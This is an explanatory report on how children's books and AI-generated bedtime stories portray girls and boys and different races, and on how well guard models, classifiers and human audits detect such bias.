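Prize-winning books reach a lot of children. *What We Teach about Race and Gender* (Adukia, Eble and colleagues, 2023) reports that library users borrow winners of the Newbery and the Caldecott, the two best-known American awards, about four times as often as other children's books. The study covered 1,130 books honoured by 19 awards between 1923 and 2019. Some of these awards recognise books about particular groups, such as Black Americans or women.

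A program counted gendered words, including pronouns, first names and words like "queen". Female words made up 34% to 45% of the total in every collection except the one honouring books about women and girls, where the figure was 56%. More than 90% of the famous people named in the Newbery and Caldecott books were white. Black people's share of the famous names has moved closer to their share of the population over the last three decades.

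Women and girls appeared more often in the pictures than in the words. Adukia and colleagues suggest that some books may include female characters in the illustrations but give them little part in the story. They also found that characters in the Newbery and Caldecott books had lighter skin than characters of the same apparent race in the other collection. The program that classified faces by race and gender was trained on photographs, so it probably made more mistakes with drawings.

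Brookings' *What award-winning children's books teach children about race and gender*, by the same team, covers how the books portray people as well as how often they appear. Writers were more likely to describe females by their looks and family roles, and males by their competence and roles in business. A century ago, the language around males was also much more positive, but that gap has disappeared from recent books. Someone who measured only tone would therefore conclude that the books now treat the sexes alike. The racial gap in tone has narrowed, but many contemporary stories still use more negative language around Black characters.

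The pattern also appears outside the United States. *Gender Roles in Chinese Children's Picture Books* reviews many studies showing that male characters outnumber female ones and that illustrators dress girls in bows and lace and boys in plain, dark clothes.

### Who does what in fairy tales

A fairy tale can have a heroine but give her little to do. In *Are Fairy Tales Fair?*, Toro Isaza, Xu and colleagues (2023) used software to list what the characters do, and what happens to them, in 278 tales. Of 33,577 events involving male or female characters, 69% involved males.

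To allow for this imbalance, the researchers compared the sexes using odds ratios. If 2% of female characters' events and 1% of male characters' events involve cooking, the odds ratio is about 2. They tested 257 combinations of an event type and a role (doing something or having it done to you), and about a quarter of them, or roughly 64, differed reliably between the sexes. Chance alone would produce about 13 such differences, so most are probably real.

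The stereotyped differences were largest in grooming, cleaning, cooking and textiles for female characters, and in success, failure and aggression for male characters. But two results went against the stereotype. Male characters helped others more, often their mothers or someone on a quest. Female characters were 6.8 times as likely to defy authority, because so many tales about girls begin with the heroine disobeying her parents.

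An audit only for passive heroines would miss those disobedient girls. The software also could not identify "the girl" and "Cinderella" as the same person, and most of the tales came from northern and western Europe.

Many human-written books associate girls with care, as the generated stories do. But the studies used different measures, so they don't show which kind of story is more stereotyped.

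### Two stories about maths

*Exposure to stereotype-relevant stories shapes children's implicit gender stereotypes* (Block, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) reports the experiment closest to the question. At a science centre in North America, a researcher read two short stories to each of 336 children aged six to eleven. Each story followed a boy and a girl from childhood to adulthood.

One group heard stereotyped stories, in which the boys loved maths and grew up to have jobs such as maths professor, while the girls loved reading and had jobs such as writer. A second group heard the same stories with the boys and girls swapped. A third group heard similar stories about swimming and tennis.

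The children then took an implicit association test, which infers associations from reaction times. They used two buttons to sort pictures of boys and girls and spoken words about maths and reading. In one round, boys shared a button with maths and girls shared one with reading, and in another round the pairs were reversed. A child who was faster when boys went with maths got a positive score, and zero meant no difference. After the researchers dropped 18 children who made too many mistakes, the results were:

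| Stories the children heard | Children | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Boys like maths, girls like reading | 100 | 0.20 |
| Swimming and tennis | 115 | 0.10 |
| Girls like maths, boys like reading | 103 | 0.02 |

The gap between the first and last groups has an effect size of 0.49, or about half a standard deviation, a measure of how much children within a group differ. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen child from the first group would score higher than one from the last group about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

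The stereotyped stories also raised scores compared with the sports stories, with an effect size of 0.30. This comparison matters more for the question of harm because it suggests that stereotyped stories strengthened an association children already had. However, the evidence is weaker. Block and colleagues assigned children to the two maths versions at random but tested the sports group a few months later, so something other than the stories could explain the difference. With 100 and 115 children, the comparison also had only about a 60% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.30.

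The stories did not detectably change how strongly children associated maths with themselves, how much they said they liked it, or how good they thought they were at it. Those outcomes are closer to what would worry a parent. A girl might become a little quicker to pair maths with boys and still enjoy her maths lessons as much as before.

The test measures two associations together, boys with maths and girls with reading, so a score can't show which one the stories changed. Children may also show an association on the test without believing it, and psychologists disagree about how well such tests work.

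The effect was clear in the younger half of the children, those under about nine, but not in the older half. The difference between the two halves was small enough to be due to chance, so it is not good evidence that younger children are more impressionable.

Both stories were ordinary and friendly, and the researchers describe the characters as doing things they enjoyed and were good at. Swapping the boys and girls changed how the stories affected the children, but it added no rudeness for a toxicity classifier to detect. However, the stereotype was obvious, since every boy in the stereotyped version preferred maths and every girl preferred reading, whereas generated stories for daughters and sons overlap a great deal.

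### Other experiments with pictures and stories

Block and colleagues knew of only one earlier experiment that tried to change children's implicit gender stereotypes. In that experiment, Galdi and colleagues gave six-year-olds a picture to colour in. Girls who coloured a picture of a girl solving a maths problem while a boy failed showed a weaker link between maths and boys afterwards. The same picture did not weaken the link in boys, and a stereotyped picture did not strengthen it in either group. This last result conflicts with the results from the maths stories, so the evidence that stereotyped material strengthens stereotypes rests on fewer studies than the evidence that reversed material weakens them.

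Experiments on race show a similar imbalance. Block and colleagues describe two in which primary school children heard stories about admirable Black characters. The stories reduced the children's implicit preference for white people for up to an hour, but attempts to increase it failed. In one of the experiments, children aged nine to twelve responded but those aged five to eight did not.

Stories can also affect what children say they believe. *Sexist textbooks*, an analysis of 1,255 schoolbooks from 34 countries, describes a study in Bangladesh that gave children gender-sensitive stories. Afterwards they were more likely to agree that girls and boys should both do chores, play football and do the same things when they grow up. According to the analysis, this study is an exception, as there is little causal evidence about bias in textbooks.

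Stories can also influence children in ways unrelated to gender. *Humans (really) are animals*, a study of what picture books teach children about nature, cites earlier research on popular storybooks from the United States and Taiwan. The American books showed more excited characters and fewer calm ones. Reading such books to children influenced which activities they preferred and who they thought looked happy. Excited characters are not stereotypes, but the children apparently learned from them that excitement is good, without the text having to state it.

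Some of the evidence comes from very small groups. For *Essentialism promotes children's inter-ethnic bias*, researchers read one of three stories to each of 48 Jewish six-year-olds in Israel, with 16 children per story. One story presented being Jewish or Arab as inherited and permanent, and the members of each group as alike. Another mentioned the two groups without making these claims. The researchers concluded that such beliefs increase bias. But a comparison of two groups of 16 has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect size is about 1, twice the largest in the maths experiment. Small studies that do find an effect therefore tend to overestimate it.

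### Learning from general statements

Psychologists have proposed that one main way children could learn a stereotype from a polite story is through general statements about a group, such as "girls are gentle", which linguists call generics.

In *Cultural transmission of social essentialism*, Rhodes, Leslie and Tworek (2012) tested how the wording of a story affects children's beliefs about a group. They made a picture book about Zarpies, people who differed in sex, race and age. The group was invented, so the children could not already have a stereotype about it. Some four-year-olds heard general statements, such as that Zarpies are scared of ladybirds, while others heard the same statements about a single Zarpie. Those who heard the general statements were more likely to see Zarpies as a fundamentally distinct kind of people whose traits come from what they are. Adults responded in the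 same way.

Cimpian and Markman found something similar for gender in a 2011 study that Lewis and colleagues describe. Children were more likely to link an unfamiliar game with gender when an adult introduced it by saying that girls are really good at it than when the adult said that there was a girl who was good at it. Both sentences are compliments, and they differ by only a few words.

It is less clear what children conclude from such sentences. Noyes and Keil (2020), in *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, told 240 American children aged four to nine about another invented group. Some children heard general statements about the group's biology, and others heard general statements about its culture. In both cases, the children inferred that the group's traits were not accidental. However, four- and five-year-olds thought the members had learned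 the traits from other people, and older children thought the traits were inborn only when the statements were about biology.

A child who hears that girls are gentle may conclude that people teach girls to be gentle. That belief is arguably correct about society, and it is less rigid than the belief that girls are born gentle. It could still influence a girl who wants to do what people expect of her.

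Some sentences meant to promote equality can carry a stereotype. The 2018 paper *"Girls are as good as boys at math" implies that boys are probably better*, by Chestnut and Markman, studied sentences like the one quoted in its title, which makes boys the standard for girls. Participants attributed more natural talent to whichever group served as the standard, even though they judged such sentences to be unbiased when asked directly. Similarly, a story that says Elsie could climb "as well as any boy" might suggest that boys are naturally better climbers. But the participants were adults, and young children might not draw the same inference.

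Generics are not especially common in stories. *The Role of Book Features in Young Children's Transfer of Information*, a review of how children learn from picture books, notes that narrative books contain fewer of them than information books. Elsie's story contains none. But adults nearly always talk about a picture book when they read it to a small child, and *Storybooks aren't just for fun* found that mothers and toddlers used equal amounts of generic language when sharing narrative and non-narrative books. It cites an earlier study in which generics made up 4.7% of what parents and toddlers said while looking at picture books, a higher share than during play with toys. If a father finishes Elsie's story and adds "Girls are so kind, aren't they?", he has made a general statement that no check of the story's text could detect.

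### Learning from repeated examples

The other proposed route is association, which needs no general statement. If a child often sees two things together, such as girls and kitchens, thinking of one may start to bring the other to mind. Block and colleagues cite experiments in which children quickly formed associations with invented groups, both from direct statements and from seeing a group repeatedly paired with something. Their own maths stories also relied on examples of particular children.

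This route fits generated stories better, because the audits mostly found differences in how often words and settings appear. Lewis and colleagues give several reasons why children could learn from such patterns in books. Parents find it hard to contradict an unstated message, and a child may take a parent's choice of a book as approval of its contents. Children also hear mostly about characters of their own gender, so they may have few examples of girls or boys who behave differently.

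But this matching also makes it harder to learn a contrast. Each of the maths stories had a boy and a girl, so children could compare the two. A daughter whose parents always request stories for a daughter might hear about many gentle heroines and few male heroes of any kind. She could learn from these stories that girls are gentle, but not that boys are less so. Lewis and colleagues raise this as an open question about ordinary books. A brother and sister who listen to each other's stories would be able to compare girls with boys.

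Children learn gender stereotypes from somewhere. Bian, Leslie and Cimpian (2017), in *Gender stereotypes about intellectual ability emerge early and influence children's interests*, asked children aged five to seven to guess which of several people was "really, really smart". Girls chose their own gender about as often as boys did at age five, but less often than boys at six and seven. Girls aged six and seven were also less interested than boys in a game described as for very clever children, but no less interested in one for children who try hard.

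Golestaneh, Krishnan and colleagues reanalysed data from this study and reached the same conclusion about age. Their result makes a mistake in the original statistics less likely, but they didn't test new children. Neither study shows where the belief comes from. Six is also about the age when many children start school and hear the opinions of new teachers, friends and other people.

### Stories, families and schools

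Children learn about gender from parents, toys and classmates, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of stories. Lewis and colleagues cite research in which adults commented more on girls' appearance and helpfulness, and more on boys' size and physical skill. By age two or three, children know which household activities people associate with women and men.

Surveys may not be able to show whether stereotyped books give children stereotyped beliefs, because parents choose the books. If parents with traditional views choose traditional books, a survey can't separate the influence of the books from that of the parents. Adukia and colleagues found that parents of daughters bought books with more female words than people without children did, and that book purchases in an area matched local political views on race and immigration.

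*Boys Write About Boys* (2019), a study of gender in children's reading and writing, notes that gendered language might help create stereotypes or might only reflect ones people already hold, and that direct causal evidence is lacking. Lewis and colleagues likewise acknowledge that they did not test whether books cause the associations children form, and they cite reviews finding that shared reading has only small effects even on children's language skills.

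Children may also keep fiction separate from real life. The review of picture books suggests they may use a book's genre to decide whether its information applies only inside the story. A child who knows that foxes don't talk may also doubt that Elsie shows what real girls are like. However, a girl helping with breakfast is harder to recognise as make-believe than a talking fox.

Experiments assign stories to children at random, which avoids the problem of parents' choices, but most measure the effect within minutes. There is little evidence about how long such effects last, and it is mixed. Block and colleagues cite research in which several methods of reducing adults' implicit racial bias stopped working within 24 hours. They also cite a study in which television programmes that countered stereotypes reduced children's racial bias for up to four weeks.

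### From two stories to years of bedtimes

A rough calculation shows how much depends on whether the effects last. It compares the invented expedition stories, of which 60% fit the stereotype and 40% reverse it, with a collection split evenly between the two kinds. The assumed effects, suggested by the averages in the maths experiment, are a rise of 0.10 in a child's score after hearing a stereotyped story and a fall of 0.08 after a reversed one.

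The tilted collection replaces one reversed story in ten with a stereotyped one, so it would raise the average score by a tenth of 0.18, or 0.018. That is about a twentieth of the standard deviation, and researchers would need roughly 6,000 children in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. The difference in agency words is smaller in real generated stories than in this collection, so the effect of those stories might be smaller too.

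If each story's effect disappears before the next bedtime, the difference never grows beyond 0.018. But if 90% of the effect remains from one night to the next, the nightly effects add up to ten times as much, or 0.18, which is as large as the gap between the stereotyped and swapped groups in the maths experiment. Effects on real children probably don't add up this neatly, and after hundreds of similar stories a child may stop learning anything new from them. Still, the experiment is compatible with both an effect too small to matter and one that a parent should care about.

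Generated stories might also affect children differently from the stories in these experiments, which all came from people. Block and colleagues suggest that children may absorb information faster when it seems to be about them. A story that a parent requests for "my daughter", perhaps with her name and favourite animal in it, is more obviously about her than a story about Emily the writer. This could strengthen the effect of a stereotype, or equally that of a story in which she leads an expedition.

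Researchers could measure how generated stories affect children by randomly assigning families to receive ordinary or balanced ones for several months. They would need to test the children again some weeks after the stories stopped, and record which activities the children chose as well as their reaction times.

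## Other ways to check children's stories for bias, and their accuracy

To compare ordinary stories with balanced ones, researchers would first need a way to tell whether a collection is balanced. A toxicity score can't show this, but other checks test for bias more directly. Some classify a single story as biased or not, while others measure how a text portrays its characters or compare many stories.

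### Safety labels for children's stories

*PG-STORY* (Tsai, Oraby and colleagues, 2024) presents safety labels for stories told to children under ten, with five categories of unsafe content: profanity and slurs, sex and nudity, violence and scariness, alcohol and other drugs, and discrimination and bias. The last covers explicit or implicit insults and discriminatory language about characteristics such as gender, ethnicity, religion and appearance. This category is broader than open abuse, but it probably doesn't cover Elsie's story, in which everything said about her is complimentary.

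Three crowd workers labelled each of 1,000 short stories and excerpts, typically about five sentences long. They judged the whole passage first and then each sentence, because a passage can be biased even if every sentence looks harmless by itself. For example, a story might include three thieves who all come from the same foreign village, without expressing prejudice in any one sentence.

The workers often disagreed. Cohen's kappa for all five categories together was only 0.26 for whole passages and 0.27 for sentences. The workers marked passages as violent or scary 1,315 times and as biased 406 times, so much of the disagreement may have been about violent or scary content rather than bias.

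Tsai and colleagues also trained a classifier to find unsafe content, using posts from Reddit, Twitter, Wikipedia and YouTube. On similar posts, it found 98% of the unsafe ones, compared with 41% for both Perspective and Detoxify at a threshold of 0.5. It found 93% of the posts containing discrimination or bias, and the other two found 61%.

This comparison favoured the new classifier, which had learned from the same collection. The researchers had also labelled many of the posts by matching them against a list of about 1,690 harmful words, and a classifier can learn such a list. The 93% is therefore weak evidence of how well the classifier would work on stories. A more basic limitation is that it scores a passage by averaging the scores of its sentences, so if each sentence about the three thieves scores near zero, the passage does too.

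The researchers tried the classifier on 85 stories by ChatGPT, and it flagged 52% of them. That share isn't typical of ChatGPT, because they had asked for stories that were "violent", "savage" or "twisted". Even so, the classifier did not flag one about a pirate who hunts whales with cruel harpoons.

Finally, they trained a story generator to label its own sentences and finished stories as safe or unsafe. In a test on 30 stories, its labels were right for 73% of the sentences but only 63% of the whole stories. With so few stories, the true figure for whole stories could be between about 45% and 80%. A second program rewrote sentences that the generator had labelled unsafe, with mixed results. One rewrite changed a T-rex running from a construction machine into a T-rex "chased by a construction project deadline".

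### Guard models and written policies

A guard model can check specifically for bias if its policy mentions bias. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of guard models from IBM. Each model takes a request, an answer and a written definition of a risk, and returns "Yes" or "No" with a probability. One of the built-in risks is social bias, defined as prejudice based on identity or characteristics.

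Their example of a biased answer describes one invented people, the Karethians, as resilient under the pressures of leadership, and another, the Dravaren, as nurturing and better suited to supporting roles. The wording is polite, but it draws the contrast between agency and communion, so the model is clearly meant to detect stereotypes of this kind. However, the example openly compares two groups, while Elsie's story makes no claim about girls in general.

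Padhi and colleagues report an AUC of 0.871 for Granite Guardian over several tests of harmful content, but this result isn't for bias alone. *CoBia* (2025), a study of bias in conversations with LLMs, reports that Granite Guardian finds more of the harmful text than Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, but that more of its flags are wrong.

Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias*, tested how well several systems detect bias in twelve collections of English text. They gave Llama Guard and a general LLM a written policy on social bias and ten labelled examples similar to the text being checked. They also trained smaller models on part of the data. The table shows F1 scores for seven of the collections.

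| Collection | Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B (general LLM) | DeBERTa (trained for the task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain (hateful posts) | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| ToxiGen (mostly implicit hate) | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| RedditBias (stereotypes) | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| StereoSet (stereotypes) | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| BBQ (stereotypes) | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| WinoBias, first type (gender and jobs) | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.92 |
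| BEC-Pro (gender and jobs) | 0.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

Llama Guard did as well as the others on hateful text but missed most of the stereotypes in StereoSet and BBQ, and nearly all the sentences linking gender with jobs. The policy and examples included instructions to look for social bias, so a lack of instructions can't explain these misses. Llama Guard's original training on harmful content probably mattered more.

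The general LLM found far more, but it also flagged 56% of the unbiased texts across all the collections, compared with 19% for Llama Guard and 23% for DeBERTa. DeBERTa's perfect score on BEC-Pro suggests that it had learned how those sentences are built, and it might do much worse on a story. Even at its average error rates, if 20 of 1,000 story sentences contained a stereotype, DeBERTa would catch about 19 and wrongly flag about 220 of the other 980.

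Smaller studies also suggest caution. *DyMT-ESB* (2026) applied ShieldGemma to conversations in which one LLM played the user and another answered, and biased answers remained after filtering. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) compared a model's answers before and after compression. A graduate student labelled 400 answers without seeing Llama Guard's results. Llama Guard was right 88% of the time when it found no change in safety between two answers, but it was much less reliable when it found a change on two of the three sets of questions.

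Labelled examples seem to help models identify stereotypes. In *Stereotype Detection as a Catalyst for Enhanced Bias Detection* (2025), three small open models had F1 scores, averaged over the two classes, of 0.32 to 0.55 without examples and 0.65 to 0.69 with five.

A story service can also write its own policy. IBM lets users of Granite Guardian supply their own criteria, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models judge text against a policy the user provides. Checking one rule at a time is probably better. *SafePyramid* (2026), a test of guard models on such policies, found that the gpt-oss-safeguard models did much better when given the relevant rule than when they had to find it in a whole policy. The notes on Ollama's *Granite Guardian 4.1* page advise users to test their own criteria before relying on them.

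For stories, the most useful criterion to give a guard model might be a feature that isn't wrong in itself. A service could have the model answer "Does the story praise the hero's looks?" for every story, and count the answers instead of using them to filter stories. A "Yes" is no reason to delete a story, but if the answer is "Yes" for 40% of daughters' stories and 15% of sons', the service has found a pattern.

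### Regard, power and agency

Regard scores measure how a text makes a social group look. They differ from sentiment scores, which rate the general tone. "She was thrilled to get the cleaning job after years of failure" has a cheerful tone, but it doesn't show the woman as someone others look up to. A regard classifier labels a passage about a person or group as positive, neutral or negative.

Researchers then compare each label's share between groups. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026), a study of a training method that protects personal data, reports the gaps in positive, neutral and negative regard between men and women and between white and Black people. It also reports the average size of the three gaps. If the positive, neutral and negative shares are 80%, 15% and 5% for sons' stories and 70%, 25% and 5% for daughters' stories, the gaps are 10, 10 and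 0 percentage points, and the average is 6.7.

Measuring regard can therefore show that stories portray one group worse than another, but it does not reliably distinguish between kinds of praise. A good regard classifier should label both the story about lovely, kind Elsie and the story about brave Tom as positive. If all the stories in a collection were like these two, the average gap in regard between the groups would be zero.

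Connotation frames come closer to measuring the difference between Elsie and Tom. They label verbs by what each one implies about the people involved. In "Tom led his friends home", the verb implies that Tom acts on his own initiative (agency) and has authority over his friends (power). In "Elsie obeyed the queen", the queen has the power even though Elsie is the subject. A program finds each verb, works out who did what to whom, and adds up the labels for each character.

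Labelling each character's verbs avoids a weakness of plain word counts, since a king's orders count towards the king and not the heroine. But the program has to link "she", "the girl" and "Elsie" to the same person, which the software in Toro Isaza and colleagues' fairy-tale study could not always do. Verbs also leave out a lot of detail. Elsie and Tom get the same label because each "found" a fox, although Elsie found hers in her garden and Tom found his after crossing a river in the dark.

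### Benchmark scores and bedtime stories

*Bias in Language Models* examined whether a service can choose a model that does well on a standard test of gender and occupation bias instead of measuring the stories themselves. The test gives a model the start of a sentence, such as "carpenter is", and compares the probability that the next word is male ("he", "boy") with the probability that it is female ("she", "girl").

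For the more realistic test, the researchers asked each model for bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a particular job. They used 40 jobs, half held mostly by women and half mostly by men, and collected at least 30 stories per job from each model. They counted a story as male if most of its gendered pronouns were male. They did the same with profiles of imaginary customers and exercises for people learning English.

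They calculated three measures. Suppose that 24 of 30 stories about carpenters have a male hero and 24 of 30 stories about nurses have a female one:

- Neutrality is the average size of the gap between male and female shares, whatever its direction. Here it is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.
- Skew keeps the direction, so the two gaps cancel out and it is 0.
- The stereotype measure subtracts the share of stories that go against the usual gender for the job from the share that match it, which gives 0.6.

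If the model instead made 24 of the 30 heroes male for both jobs, neutrality would still be 0.6, but skew would rise to 0.6 and the stereotype measure would fall to 0. A service using only one measure could easily miss a problem.

The standard test did not reliably predict bias in the stories. The rank correlations between its results and those for the stories were −0.07 for neutrality, 0.57 for skew and 0.36 for the stereotype measure, and none was statistically significant. When the researchers used the standard test to pick the least biased of three Llama 2 models, the choice matched the realistic tests' results no more often than a random choice would.

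These correlations rest on only seven models, because the probabilities that the standard test needs were unavailable for two of the nine in the study. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant, so the study can't rule out a moderate relationship. The models are also old. Still, anyone who uses a benchmark score as evidence about stories needs to show that the score predicts something about them, and this study found no good evidence that it does.

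The results of the realistic tests did not predict each other either. Results for bedtime stories had an average correlation of 0.04 with those for customer profiles and 0.06 with those for language exercises, so a service that sells bedtime stories has to test the stories themselves.

### A small audit for a story service

Suppose a company sells stories about a child's favourite animal or hobby and wants to know whether it gives daughters and sons different roles. Before anyone sees the results, it writes down what it will count. Its main question might be whether the hero or someone else solves the story's central problem. It could also record whether the story describes the hero's looks and whether the hero leaves home. If it tests 20 such traits at the usual 5% level, about one will appear to differ by chance, so it should choose the main question in advance.

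Next, the company writes 20 requests like those its customers make, such as "Write a story for my daughter, who loves volcanoes", and a second version of each with "son" in place of "daughter". It generates 25 stories from each version, or 1,000 in total. It should use the finished product, including any hidden instructions and filters, because these can change the stories. It also records refusals, in case the product refuses one version of a request more often.

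The company then uses a guard model or general LLM to answer its questions about each story. Suppose the model labels the hero as solving the problem in 330 of the 500 sons' stories (66%) and 280 of the 500 daughters' (56%). The log ratio is 0.16, and the 95% confidence interval for the 10-point gap runs from about 4 to 16 points. With only 50 stories in each group, the interval would run from −9 to 29, so the company could not tell whether there was a gap.

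This calculation treats the stories as independent, but 25 stories about volcanoes may have similar plots, so the company should also calculate the gap separately for each of the 20 requests. If the whole gap comes from the volcano and dinosaur requests, the problem is narrower than it appears from the total.

Three people then read each story in a sample and say who solved the problem, without knowing which version of the request produced the story. The company picks 100 stories from each group at random. In half of each group, it changes the hero's name and pronouns to the other gender, so that readers can't tell whether a story about a girl began as a daughter's story or a son's, though some clues will remain, such as long golden hair.

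The sample is too small to confirm a 10-point gap by itself. It is mainly meant to show whether the LLM makes different mistakes about girls and boys. Suppose the hero solves the problem in 65% of the stories in both groups, but the LLM misses this in one in five of those daughters' stories and one in twenty of those sons' stories. The measured rates would then be 52% for daughters and about 62% for sons, a false gap of about 10 points.

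In samples of 100, those error rates would mean about 13 mistakes on the daughters' stories and 3 on the sons', a difference the company would probably notice. A single figure for the LLM's overall accuracy would not show this difference. Muthukumarana and colleagues found that LLM judges can agree poorly with people about such traits, so this check is essential.

If the gap holds up, the company can change its instructions to the model and repeat the audit on new stories. It needs the second audit because telling models to avoid stereotypes had only a small and uncertain effect in tests by Le Jeune and colleagues.

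### Costs, and stereotypes in the plot

Most of the cost is paying people to read the stories. If a person needs two minutes to read a story and answer the questions, reading 200 stories three times each takes 20 hours. An audit that also compared five family backgrounds, with 200 stories for each, would take 100 hours. The company would have to pay again for each language and whenever it switched to a new model.

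The audit can also miss stereotypes in the plot. Suppose Elsie solves the problem as often as Tom does, but she asks her father's permission first, or the troll lets her pass because she is pretty, or the village is amazed that a girl could do it. The audit would count each of these as a story in which the heroine solves the problem. Like the guessing test of Rooein and colleagues, it would also miss a stereotype equally common in both groups, unless somebody thought to count it.

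People have to read the stories without a checklist to find patterns nobody has thought of. In *The Bias that Lies Beneath*, Babonnaud, Delouche and Lahlouh propose that people do this by comparing the answers to matched prompts. One set starts with a request for a description of a successful entrepreneur called Jordan. Later versions add that Jordan is German or change the name to Abdelkader. The researchers argue that bias takes too many forms for classifiers and fixed datasets to catch all of it.

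Babonnaud and colleagues tried the method on one small Mistral model. The method starts by asking the model to label its own answers as stereotypical, offensive or neutral, but a model that doesn't recognise a stereotype may well label it neutral. Having people compare the stories is more useful. A company could ask a few people to read 30 pairs of stories and write down any differences they notice.

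If several readers mention the father's permission, the company can turn that into a question and count how often it comes up in new stories. The company shouldn't do the count on the same 30 pairs, which would probably exaggerate the pattern because it stood out to readers there.

### Safety tests of AI for children

Some tests of AI systems for children do check for stereotypes. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) tests how LLMs answer questions from children aged seven to eleven and uses another LLM to grade the answers. The grading rules penalise answers that reinforce stereotypes. A good answer must reject stereotypes and correct false generalisations without shaming the child for asking.

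This standard is much better than checking for rude words, and it should catch a model that tells a child that girls are bad at maths. But it applies to single answers, not to stories. A model could correct that claim every time a child made it and still give boys most of the leading roles in its bedtime stories.

Besides adult supervision, Shen and colleagues recommend that products like their reading-practice generator use software to filter for toxicity and related harms. They also recommend that developers block or review stories with humiliation or insults about appearance, and tell users that stories may contain errors or unsuitable content. These measures would help with the story in which one character tells another that he's too fat, but not with a bias spread across thousands of friendly stories.

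### What a parent can judge from one story

A parent reading a single story can spot an insult, a frightening scene or a narrator who says that all good girls help with breakfast. They may also be better than any classifier at noticing that the story treats their own child as a foreigner. Unlike a filter, they can stop and talk about it with the child.

A parent can quickly check for subtler bias by imagining the story with a different character. If the story about Elsie would seem odd with a boy in her place, the parent has noticed an expectation about boys and girls. That doesn't make it a bad story, and the expectation may be the parent's own. The test also doesn't measure how often the model writes such stories.

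Keeping a tally over ten stories helps a little. If the hero leads in half of a model's stories on average, about 17% of ten-story sets will still have three or fewer heroes who lead, so a low count is weak evidence that the model is biased. But the tally is an exact record of what the child has heard. A parent whose daughter has heard seven stories about comforting animals and three about expeditions can ask for an expedition tomorrow without knowing what caused the imbalance.
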